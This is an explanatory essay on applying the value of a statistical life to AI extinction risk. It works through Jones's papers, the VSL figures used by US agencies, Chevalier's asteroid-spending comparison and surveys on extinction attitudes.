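# How much output to give up to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe: estimates from the value of a statistical life

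## The question and the terms it needs

Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A few economists and lawyers have applied that value to catastrophes that could kill everyone, first asteroid strikes and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), to estimate how much output a society should give up to reduce the risk.

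Suppose a policy would cut the chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years by 0.1 percentage point, say from 1% to 0.9%. How much output should the United States give up for it? The country has about 340 million people. Each year they produce about $86,000 of output per person and consume about $56,000, so 1% of output equals about 1.5% of consumption.

The probability in this example is the extinction risk, δ. An estimate of δ needs to state the period it covers, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, used tsunamis to show why the period matters. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the expected toll is 2,500 a year, and the yearly cost of protection must be compared with that yearly toll. An estimate of δ also needs to state which safety measures it assumes, because a forecast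 that assumes a large safety effort is not an estimate of the risk without one. The risk reduction, Δ, is the fall in δ that the policy causes, in percentage points.

### What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total a group will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it, the VSL is $10 million, which is about what US agencies use. The example comes from Platypus Economics, a newsletter that took up AI safety in September 2026.

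The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, that rate is $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death. Nobody in the group knows whose death the money prevents, so the VSL is not a price on a named person's life, and nobody has agreed to die for $10 million. The rate does not hold for large risks. If it did, a one-in-six chance of death would be worth about $1.7 million, but Posner, in an example that The Harvard Crimson retold, thought most people would want perhaps billions of dollars to play one round of Russian roulette.

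Regulators use the value of a statistical life to judge whether a safety measure, such as airbags, is worth its cost. Platypus Economics estimates that each year airbags in American cars cost about $6 billion and prevent about 5,000 deaths, or $1.2 million per death prevented. At $10 million per life, preventing those deaths is worth $50 billion.

### Three questions that share one value of life

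Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person or society could give up for a stated cut in risk without being worse off. For the policy above, it is 0.1% of $10 million, or $10,000 a person, paid once for the whole ten years. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in extinction risk that would justify a policy's cost. It equals the cost per person divided by $10 million, so a policy that costs $1,000 a person breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points.

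Optimal spending is the amount at which the last dollar spent on safety buys a dollar's worth of risk reduction. On the figures above, Americans' WTP for the protection airbags provide is $50 billion a year, but nobody proposes spending that much, because $6 billion already buys it. Parson (2007) raised this objection to setting a budget by the size of a loss in *The Big One*, a review of a book by Posner. The right amount to spend on a catastrophic risk is zero if no available measure can reduce it, and small if a cheap measure removes it.

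The effect of safety spending depends on two further quantities. The removable share, φ, is the part of the extinction risk that unlimited safety spending could eliminate. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of that removable risk that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate. Suppose the risk is 1% over ten years and both φ and ξ are 0.5. Unlimited spending would cut the risk by half a percentage point, for which WTP is $50,000 a person. Spending a full year's GDP, or $86,000 a person, would cut it by a quarter of a point, worth $25,000. If each equal outlay removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, early dollars reduce the risk more than later ones, but even the first dollar buys a reduction worth only about 40 cents, so optimal spending is zero.

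If spending a tenth of a year's GDP reduced the risk as much as spending a full year's GDP did before, the first dollar spent would return about four dollars, and the best total to spend would be roughly $17,000 a person, or 2% of GDP a year for ten years. WTP would still be $50,000.

The values 1%, 0.5 and 0.5 are the baseline in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). The paper's optimum is 15.8% of GDP a year, not zero. Over ten years, that comes to about $136,000 a person. Removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, so 15.8% cannot be the optimum in the sense used here. The March 2025 working paper appears to count spending in ten-year blocks of GDP but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes the spending look a tenth of its real size.

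Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had instead asked how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for AI that would make people much richer. Acceptable risk, δ*, is the highest one-time extinction risk at which using the AI is still better in expectation than not using it. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, δ* is about 35% under one assumption about how people value extra consumption and 4.9% under another, with a VSL of $10 million in both cases. Neither figure shows how much to spend on reducing the risk. A country willing to accept a 4.9% risk for the sake of growth should still be willing to pay roughly $10,000 per person to reduce it to 4.8%.

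### Utility, curvature and discounting

The gap between 35% and 4.9% comes from the shape of utility. Utility is the economists' term for how good a stretch of life is for the person living it, expressed as a number that rises with consumption, c. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and the curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, a further dollar is worth half as much to them as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. Jones uses the standard formula, in which death scores zero and ū is a constant that makes life worth living:

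u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so equal percentage gains add equal utility. In the newsletter's example, going from $50,000 to $55,000 is as good as going from $5 million to $5.5 million. Utility has no upper limit in this case, but when γ is above 1 it cannot exceed ū. In Jones's US calibration with γ = 2, a year at today's average consumption has a utility of 6, and a year of infinite consumption has a utility of 7. A gamble on AI then risks losing 6 to gain at most 1, which is why the acceptable risk falls so far.

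The 6 is also the value of a year of life, v(c), as a multiple of a year's consumption. The formula is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Jones gets the 6 by spreading $10 million over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year, and dividing by consumption of about $40,000. With the $56,000 in his 2025 paper, the multiple would be about 4.5, so his two papers do not start from quite the same value of life. Whenever γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption, so richer people would give up more years' worth of spending to stay alive.

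Discounting means giving less weight to well-being that arrives later. The 2025 paper uses a rate of about 1% a year, at which a year of life ten years from now counts for about 90% as much as a year today. The rate matters because a safety policy reduces output immediately, while the years of life it saves are spread over decades.

### Two ways of paying

A country can lower AI risk by spending money on safety or by slowing automation. Safety research and testing take skilled people and computers away from other uses. Jones raises the possibility of funding this work with a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. Slowing automation means going without the goods and services that AI would have produced in the meantime, a loss that is just as real even though it doesn't appear in any budget.

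Jones uses the example of Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most of this loss was never voted on as spending. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

A dollar of consumption lost by slowing AI down is the same loss as a dollar spent on safety, so WTP limits the sum of the two. Slowing AI down also postpones any medical advances it would bring, and it costs more the faster AI would have raised output. But delay can give safety researchers time to reduce the risk before anyone uses the system, a possibility that *The A.I. Dilemma* mentions but leaves out of its model. A safety budget need not slow growth much, but it does little to reduce the risk if ξ is low.

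### From asteroids to AI

Posner, a federal appeals judge and law professor, applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book covers asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson, Posner set superintelligent machines aside on the grounds that they needed decades more science. Posner put the cost of extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. He got the $50,000 by dividing the usual value of a life by 100, as he did for any probability of death below one in a million. He gave three reasons for this reduction, and Parson found none of them persuasive.

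Jason Matheny's 2007 analysis of extinction risks used the ordinary values of a statistical life. In a passage quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), he wrote that these values would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity expected to die out within a generation.

Jones then applied the method to AI in two papers. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), on acceptable risk, circulated in November 2023 and appeared in a journal a year later. The ‌second, on safety spending, followed in March 2025. Jones writes in it that the question at first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", and that the response to Covid-19 suggested a way to approach it. The second paper assumes that someone will develop AI and covers only how much to spend on reducing its risks. Its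 baseline counts only people now alive. It finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, converts this to more than $310 billion a year and notes that justified spending was zero in about a third of the simulations. The mismatch of units would also affect these results, so they are not yet a sound basis for a budget.

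The question reached a wider public in 2026. In a May lecture (Australian Treasury, 2026), the politician Andrew Leigh said economists neglect human extinction because their tools suit marginal changes and risks with a price, but he thought abandoning cost-benefit analysis would be a mistake. In June the press reported the most startling result in *The A.I. Dilemma*, that a one-in-three chance of extinction could be worth taking for a 55-fold rise in living standards. Info San Pedro's *Riesgo de extinción a cambio de vivir mucho mejor* correctly described this as a modelling exercise and not a prediction. The result requires γ = 1 and a risk of exactly 1% for each year of AI-driven growth. In the same model, it is optimal to stop at a total risk of 4% if γ = 2, and not to use the AI at all if the yearly risk is 2%.

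By September the newsletter Platypus Economics was explaining both papers to general readers. It used them to weigh the rapid growth and better medicine that the people building AI foresee against the misuse and loss of control that some insiders fear. It concluded that safety deserves a lot more money than it now gets. It also disclosed that Jones, a friend of its author, was on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He works at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Both papers predate the move.

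## Choosing a value of life and making a first estimate

The running example uses a round $10 million for the VSL. Economists have published VSL estimates from about $1 million to $30 million, and the US agencies that publish an official figure now use somewhat more than $10 million. WTP is proportional to the VSL, so a reader who prefers another value can rescale the results below.

### Estimates from wages and surveys

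No shop sells a lower risk of death on its own, so economists infer its price from choices that combine it with something else, most often the choice of a job. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one kills 1 more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. People who take the dangerous job are accepting $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs differ in many ways at once, so economists fit an equation to the pay of large numbers of workers:

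yearly wage = a + b × (yearly risk of death at work) + effects of education, experience and so on

The coefficient b is the VSL, the extra pay that would go with certain death, extrapolated from differences in risk of a few in 100,000. Roughly 4 in 100,000 American workers die from injuries on the job each year. Even in logging, one of the deadliest jobs, only about 1 in 1,000 do, so economists can learn little from wages about larger yearly risks.

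Wage estimates can go wrong. Researchers often know the death rate in a worker's industry or occupation but not in the worker's own job, and random errors in the measured risk push b towards zero. Dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty or exhausting, and if the equation leaves this out, b comes out too high. The people who take dangerous jobs may be those who mind danger least, in which case the average person would want more money for the same risk.

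Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people what they would pay for a stated cut in risk, a method called contingent valuation. They can include retired people and ask about any risk, though researchers usually ask about small ones. Their weakness is that respondents don't actually pay. Many people's answers also change little with the size of the risk. Someone who offers $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and $200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $2 million by the second.

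Regulators mostly need values for small risks. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules cut a person's risk of death by up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, according to the agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation*, updated in January 2026. The running example falls within that range, because cutting risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point over ten years is a cut of about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. But the evidence for these values comes from people who risk dying individually, and it may not carry over to extinction.

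EPA's *Appendix B* (2024), part of the agency's guidelines for economic analysis, lists the 26 estimates EPA used to derive its VSL. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. The 21 estimates based on wages average $11.7 million, and the five based on surveys average $6.2 million. EPA fits a probability distribution to all 26, with a mean of $10.7 million and a standard deviation of $7.2 million. About 90% of the distribution lies between $1.7 million and $25 million.

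All the studies date from 1974 to 1991. EPA acknowledges that they may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes to risk, and that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error. It also notes that people usually have more choice and control over dangers at work than over pollution. Research suggests that this difference affects what people will pay for safety, but researchers disagree about the direction and size of the effect. In *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023) reviewed the later US research and concluded that there is now enough of it to revise the agency's figure.

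### What US agencies use

EPA still tells its analysts to use the old studies. Its web page gives the resulting value of a statistical life as $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or nearly $12 million at 2025 prices, and analysts apply it to everyone regardless of age or income. Starting in 2004, EPA's air office used a lower value, equivalent to $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, that had not gone through scientific peer review. EPA later went back to the higher value.

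The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department adopted its method in 2013 and adjusts the value each year for changes in prices and real incomes. The value was $9.1 million for 2012 and $12.5 million for 2022, the same year as EPA's $10.7 million.

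Neither agency has lowered its VSL since the start of 2025, but EPA has stopped using it where it mattered most. In January 2026, in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) said it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would still estimate the emissions, and would return to dollar values once it was confident enough in its models. EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, citing uncertainties about how pollution affects health, how to value deaths and which discount rate to use. The same analysis estimated that the rule would save industry a net $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate.

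Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, replied that EPA had reported uncertainty ranges for decades and that cost estimates are uncertain too. Both work at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, and Hubbell used to lead the EPA group responsible for such analyses. Newsday reported that Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt professor who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits, according to ABC News (2026).

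The change has less legal force than the reaction might suggest. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act directs EPA to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. Presidential orders require the cost-benefit analyses, which help officials choose between policies and defend them in public.

EPA's doubts are mainly about how many deaths a rule prevents, and only partly about the value of preventing a death. Anyone who finds air-pollution models too uncertain to use has much stronger grounds for rejecting an estimate of how much a policy reduces AI risk. But when officials compare a cost in dollars with a benefit that has no dollar value, they can easily end up treating the benefit as zero. The break-even risk reduction avoids part of this problem, because an analyst can calculate it from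 the cost and the VSL alone and then ask whether a policy could plausibly achieve it.

### Income and country

People with more money pay more for safety. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) analysed 277 studies from 49 countries, and its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* describes income as perhaps the most important influence on the value of a statistical life (VSL). It gives an average VSL of about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD and high-income countries. As of 2009, Canada's recommended central value was about 6.5 million Canadian dollars.

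Estimates for single countries can be erratic. Three of the 26 estimates on EPA's list come from a 1991 study by Kniesner and Leeth, who put the VSL at $1.3 million in the United States, $7.4 million in Australia and $17 million in Japan. Differences in income cannot explain a thirteenfold gap between the United States and Japan. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) point out in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that there is even less evidence from poorer countries.

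The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If income grows by a factor g and the elasticity is ε, the VSL grows by a factor g^ε. EPA uses elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. If real incomes doubled, a VSL of $10 million would become $10.6 million, $13.2 million or $20 million. EPA's science advisers supported adjusting the VSL for income growth over time, but not for differences in income between people alive today.

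Jones's utility formula implies a larger effect than any of these. In that formula, the dollar value of a year of life has an elasticity of γ + 1/v(c) with respect to consumption. The γ appears because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people, and the 1/v(c) because their years of life are better. If v(c) is 6, meaning a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption, the elasticity is about 1.2 when γ is 1 and 2.2 when γ is 2. Doubling consumption would then raise a $10 million VSL to about $22 million in the first case and $43 million in the second. This makes no difference to a policy valued at today's incomes, but it matters a great deal if the calculation assumes AI will make people several times richer.

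### Age and remaining years

Extinction would kill people of every age. The evidence on whether the VSL falls with age is mixed, even though a 20-year-old would lose far more years than a 70-year-old. Many wage studies find that it rises and then falls, peaking near the average age of the people studied, while others find no clear pattern or a steady rise. One survey found that people aged 70 and over would pay 20% less than younger people to reduce their risk of death, but the difference was not statistically significant. These methods don't cover children, who neither take dangerous jobs nor answer the surveys. Federal guidance tells agencies to value reductions in risk at least as highly for children as for adults.

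Analysts can instead value each year of life separately. They usually calculate the value of a statistical life-year by dividing the VSL by the discounted number of years a typical person has left. For someone with 40 years left, a VSL of $10 million is equivalent to $250,000 a year with no discounting, about $430,000 at a 3% discount rate, and just over $1 million at 10%.

Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, reproduces the abstract of a new paper in which Viscusi uses labour-market data to estimate the value of a life-year at $600,000 to $800,000, assuming a 3% discount rate. Over 40 years, discounted at the same rate, that gives a VSL of $14 million to $18.5 million, roughly the Department of Transportation's figure or higher. Multiplying $700,000 by 40 without discounting would give $28 million, so anyone who uses a value per life-year also needs to use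 the discount rate behind it.

EPA does not recommend this method because it assumes that every year of life has the same value, which some studies contradict. But a value per year is useful when the danger is years away. Jones assumes that any extinction would happen at the end of the ten years. A person who is 40 today would then lose only 30 years of life, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounting at 1% a year lowers it to about $6.8 million. If the danger were spread evenly over the decade, the average loss would be 35 years, worth nearly $8.8 million before discounting.

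The running example does not include this reduction. Starting from the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million would roughly offset the reduction, since three-quarters of that figure is $10.7 million.

### The first multiplication

A policy that cuts extinction risk by one percentage point raises each person's chance of survival by 1 in 100. If a life is valued at $10 million, that increase is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. This is more than the $86,000 of output that the United States produces per person in a year.

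The policy in the running example cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage point. At $10 million per life, that is worth $10,000 a person, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million people. Counting deaths gives the same total, because the policy prevents 340,000 expected deaths (0.1% of 340 million), each valued at $10 million.

The United States produces about $29 trillion a year, so $3.4 trillion is nearly 12% of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, it comes to $340 billion a year, or $1,000 a person, which is about 1.2% of GDP. If the country borrowed the full amount at 3% interest and repaid it in ten equal annual instalments, each would be about 1.4% of today's GDP. That share would fall as the economy grew.

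| Value of a statistical life | WTP per person for a 0.1-point cut | US total | Share of GDP a year, for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.2 million (average of EPA's five survey estimates, 2022 dollars) | $6,200 | $2.1 trillion | 0.7% |
| $6.8 million (Jones, extinction ten years away, discounted at 1%) | $6,800 | $2.3 trillion | 0.8% |
| $10 million (running example) | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | 1.2% |
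| $10.7 million (EPA, 2022 dollars) | $10,700 | $3.6 trillion | 1.2% |
| $14.2 million (US Department of Transportation, 2025) | $14,200 | $4.8 trillion | 1.7% |

These are upper limits on what the policy should cost, and the multiplication behind them works only for small changes in risk.

### One-time payments and yearly income

A country could pay a WTP of $100,000 per person for a one-point cut, even though that exceeds the $86,000 it produces per person in a year. The $100,000 is a single payment for a better chance of living out all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, and the country would produce about $86,000 per person again the next year. Spread over ten years, the payment would be $10,000 a year, or nearly 12% of output, which would be a heavy burden.

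The same mistake can make a policy look too cheap, for example if a cost of 1.2% of GDP a year for ten years is counted only once. The estimate must also state the period that the risk reduction covers. If a policy prevented a separate 0.1-point risk in each of the ten years, it would be worth about $10,000 a person every year, ten times as much as the policy in the running example.

Economists often express the VSL in years of consumption, which makes it easier to use with a utility function. Dividing $10 million by consumption of $56,000 a person gives about 180 years. The 0.1-point cut is worth 0.1% of that, or 0.18 of a year's consumption. Spread over ten years, this is 1.8% of consumption a year. It is the same $1,000 a year as before, but a larger percentage because consumption per person is lower than output per person.

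The 180 is not compatible with the figures in Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which values a year of life at 6 times annual consumption and assumes consumption of about $40,000 rather than $56,000. Multiplying that 6 by 40 years and $56,000 would give a VSL of $13.4 million, a third more than either paper assumes. Multiplying the 180 by $40,000 would give only $7.2 million.

Mixing price years can cause a similar error. The $56,000 is consumption in 2023. The Department of Transportation's VSL for that year is $13.2 million, or about 236 years of consumption. Dividing the department's 2025 VSL by 2023 consumption would give 254 years.

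## Whether values from small personal risks apply to extinction

The $10,000 a person in the running example relies on a value of life that economists inferred from people facing individual risks of death. That value applies to extinction only if the loss from everyone dying equals the sum of the losses from each person dying separately. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper on safety spending, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out that his method depends on this assumption and that societies may not behave as if it were true.

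### The sum-of-lives assumption

Imagine two threats to the United States. Under the first, each of 340 million people faces an independent 0.1% chance of dying. About 340,000 people will die, and the total will almost certainly fall within 2,000 of that number. Under the second, there is a 0.1% chance that all 340 million people die and a 99.9% chance that nobody does.

The expected number of deaths is 340,000 under both threats, so the sum-of-lives assumption puts the same value, $3.4 trillion, on removing either one. If pᵢ is person i's chance of dying and Vᵢ is the value of that person's life, the expected loss is

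p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + p_N V_N

and nothing in this sum depends on whether the deaths happen together. Jones puts the same point with larger numbers in *The A.I. Dilemma*. His model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases.

That is also the main argument for the assumption. The VSL is meant to reflect what people would pay for their own safety, and someone who cares only about staying alive has no reason to pay more to avoid a shared risk than an equally large separate one. A second argument is consistency. Suppose a government counted a death in a shared catastrophe as twice as bad as a separate death. If it could afford only one of two programmes, it would prevent 200,000 expected deaths from a catastrophe rather than 340,000 from disease, leaving its citizens at a higher risk of dying.

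But people care about more than their own survival. A logger who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay is pricing the risk of a death that his children and his town would outlive. Adding up the values people place on their own lives counts his children's lives, but it leaves out what he would pay for them to outlive him. This suggests that preventing extinction is worth more than the total. Other considerations suggest it is worth less, since separate deaths leave bereaved families and make some people unluckier than others, and extinction does neither.

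Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two kinds of risk should not count equally, and that this could justify accepting less risk from AI than his model allows. He does not estimate how much less.

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a different test of how people see extinction, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and extinction. If the second outcome kills 99% of people, the sum-of-lives assumption puts 99% of the total loss between the first and second outcomes and 1% between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was worse, but he expected most people to disagree. Three researchers tested his prediction, and one of them wrote about the work for the Future of Life Institute. That article, *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), reports that most people in a preliminary study thought extinction very bad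 and wanted governments to spend money on preventing it. When the researchers asked whether extinction was uniquely bad, the answers varied with how people approached the question. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, the researchers thought that reflection might lead people to Parfit's view and intuition to the opposite one.

Someone can agree with Parfit without being any more averse to shared risks, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, and the value of those people is counted separately.

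### Shared and independent risks

Some economists have looked to evolution for a reason to fear shared risks more than personal ones. Robson and Samuelson (2019) set out the basic argument in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, using a simple model in which each individual has some number of offspring and then dies.

Suppose each individual has either one or three offspring, with equal probability. If the draws are independent, a large population averages two offspring each and doubles every generation, so after ten generations it is 1,024 times as large. If everyone shares the same draw, the whole population triples in good generations and stays the same size in bad ones. After five good and five bad generations, it is only 243 times as large. Individuals who avoid the shared gamble will therefore come to outnumber those who accept it. In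 general, the long-run growth rate under independent risks is the logarithm of the average number of offspring, while under shared risks it is the average of the logarithm, which is lower.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply this argument to AI. They suggest that individuals may accept a risk of death more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, because having children protects a population against individual deaths but not against extinction. Laboratory experiments by Oprea and Robalino, described by Robson and Robalino (2025) in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give some support for this difference in attitudes. People treated shared and independent risks differently, even though only the participants shared the outcome.

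The theory is less settled than this suggests. Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, model births and deaths as continuous processes. In the simplest model of this kind, where birth and death rates do not vary with age, natural selection is neutral between shared and independent risks to those rates. Robson and Samuelson explain that this result does not conflict with the earlier one, because the two compare the gamble with different safe alternatives. In the example above, the average growth factor is 2, and a population that takes the shared gamble falls behind one that always doubles. But the average growth rate corresponds to a factor of about 1.73 per generation, and a population that takes the gamble does exactly as well as one that grows steadily at that rate.

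When Robson and Samuelson add ages to the continuous model, shared risks affect population growth again, but they do not always slow it. Rare shared changes in fertility slow growth if they affect older parents and speed it up if they affect younger ones. Rare shared changes in death rates speed up growth whichever age they affect, compared with a constant death rate equal to their average. By this measure, natural selection would favour people who prefer some shared risks of death to independent ones.

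None of these models is a good guide to how much to pay to prevent extinction. The changes in death rates that Robson and Samuelson study leave survivors who can rebuild the population. Extinction is closer to the sudden drops in population that Robatto and Szentes treat as a separate kind of risk. In the first model, a shared draw of zero offspring ends the population, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, the formula gives the same score to a 1% chance of extinction as to a 0.9% chance, so it puts no value on the policy in the running example. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find that a population grows fastest when its members differ in their aversion to shared risk, which is hard to reconcile with a single correct degree of aversion. The fact that a trait helped a population grow also doesn't by itself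 mean that a government should adopt it.

Growiec and Prettner account for extra aversion to extinction by adding it to the discount rate. This works for a path that carries the risk, because treating the yearly chance of extinction as higher than it is makes later years count for less. But if an analyst also raises the discount rate on the safe path, the years that a safety policy would save lose value too, and a society more averse to extinction would pay less to prevent it. In Jones's calculation, saving a life ten years from now is worth about $6.8 million at a 1% discount rate and $6.2 million at 2%.

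A multiplier avoids this problem. Anyone who thinks that people dying together is twice as bad as the same number dying separately can double WTP in the running example from $10,000 to $20,000 a person. The evidence so far gives no basis for choosing a particular multiplier, so the plain sum is a reasonable starting point.

### What the United States has spent on shared threats

If people valued preventing extinction at the total value of the individual lives saved, we might expect governments to spend accordingly. Chevalier checks this against spending on asteroid defence. An asteroid strike, like an AI catastrophe, could kill everyone, and a country that prevents either also protects other countries.

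Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000. The yearly chance of a smaller strike that could destroy a city is about 1 in 20,000, and she assumes a 2% chance that it would hit the United States, which covers 2% of the Earth's surface. Together these give a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year, or 2.4 in 100,000 over ten years. NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 its DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the risk, a fall of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years.

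By her rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She rounds the total up to $3 billion. Cutting the risk by 1.2 in 100,000 for 340 million people prevents about 4,080 expected deaths, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each. Jones values a life at ten times that, $7.5 million, before discounting.

Several of her inputs are open to question. She counts all 340 million Americans as lost even when the asteroid destroys only one city. If only the larger strikes count, the work prevents about 2,430 expected deaths, at a cost of $1.2 million per death prevented. DART moved a fairly small asteroid, so it may have reduced the risk from a very large one by much less than half, which would raise the cost per life further. But she also describes the reduction as permanent while counting only ten years of it. Counting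 twenty years would halve the cost per life, ignoring the extra cost of watching for asteroids.

A larger difficulty is that a low cost per life saved does not prove a low value of life. Airbags, for example, are simply cheap, at $1.2 million per death prevented. Chevalier infers value from cost by assuming constant returns to scale, meaning that each further dollar would have reduced the asteroid risk by as much as each dollar already spent. On that assumption, a government that valued each life at $7.5 million would have kept spending. But if most of the useful work was already done, stopping at $3 billion is weak evidence of what the government would have paid. Chevalier recognises this, and also that DART may have gone better than its planners expected, but she still thinks spending is probably low by the usual standards.

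The spending figure for Covid-19 is much larger. The loss of nearly 4% of GDP that Jones cites is about $3,400 a person at today's output. If that sum had eliminated the whole 0.3% mortality risk, the cost would have been about $1.1 million per death prevented.

| Threat | Cost per American | Fall in each person's risk of death | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents (airbags), each year | $18 | 1.5 in 100,000 | $1.2 million |
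| Asteroids over ten years, Chevalier's figures | $9 | 1.2 in 100,000 | $0.75 million |
| Asteroids over ten years, largest strikes only | $9 | 0.7 in 100,000 | $1.2 million |
| Covid-19, if the lost output had removed the whole risk | $3,400 | 300 in 100,000 | $1.1 million |

The asteroid programme's cost per death prevented is close to that of airbags, an ordinary safety measure against deaths that happen separately. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that Americans value preventing extinction less than preventing separate deaths.

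The last row of the table rests on a false assumption, because by Jones's count Covid killed 1.3 million Americans despite the lost output. The benefit of giving up that output was the deaths it prevented, which the 0.3% figure does not measure. At $10 million a life, a loss of $3,400 a person is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points, which would save about 117,000 American lives. The lost output may have saved many more lives than that, or fewer.

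It is also unclear how much of the loss people chose. In his paper, Jones attributes it to individuals limiting their own activity, which would be some evidence of what people would give up for their own safety. In the interview with Gilson, he attributes it to lockdowns and other public health measures, which governments imposed. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. Neither kind of protection is possible against a risk that threatens everyone at once. Covid also killed people separately while society carried on, so the response to it cannot show whether people consider extinction as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

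Jones says the analogy with Covid has many limitations. The pandemic was short, whereas the AI safety spending he considers would continue for ten years. He and two colleagues had earlier calculated that people would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid deaths, seven times the GDP actually lost.

Past spending can show that a budget is politically possible, but not that it is right. Governments may spend too little because voters do not notice small probabilities, or because each country hopes another will pay. They may also spend too much in a panic. Chevalier suggests that either of the first two reasons could explain the low spending on asteroid defense, but that people may also really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. The spending figures do not show which explanation is correct. She accepts that Jones's figures could still describe what a country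 ought to spend, if the sum of individual lives is the right measure of the loss.

Her comparison with Europe has the same limit. By a generous estimate, the European Union spends about $193 million a year on asteroid defence, roughly half as much per person as the United States. European incomes and VSL estimates are also about half as high, so the EU and the United States fall short of the VSL benchmark by a similar proportion. That could equally mean that both are reluctant to pay for protection against extinction or that both have failed to think about asteroids.

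### What people say in surveys

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about extinction, which they can't do with wage studies. But pollsters tend to ask whether preventing extinction matters, without asking what respondents would give up to prevent it.

Several surveys have used a statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters that July, 70% agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the US public agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, raised by 36% of those who disagreed,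 was that other priorities mattered more, particularly climate change.

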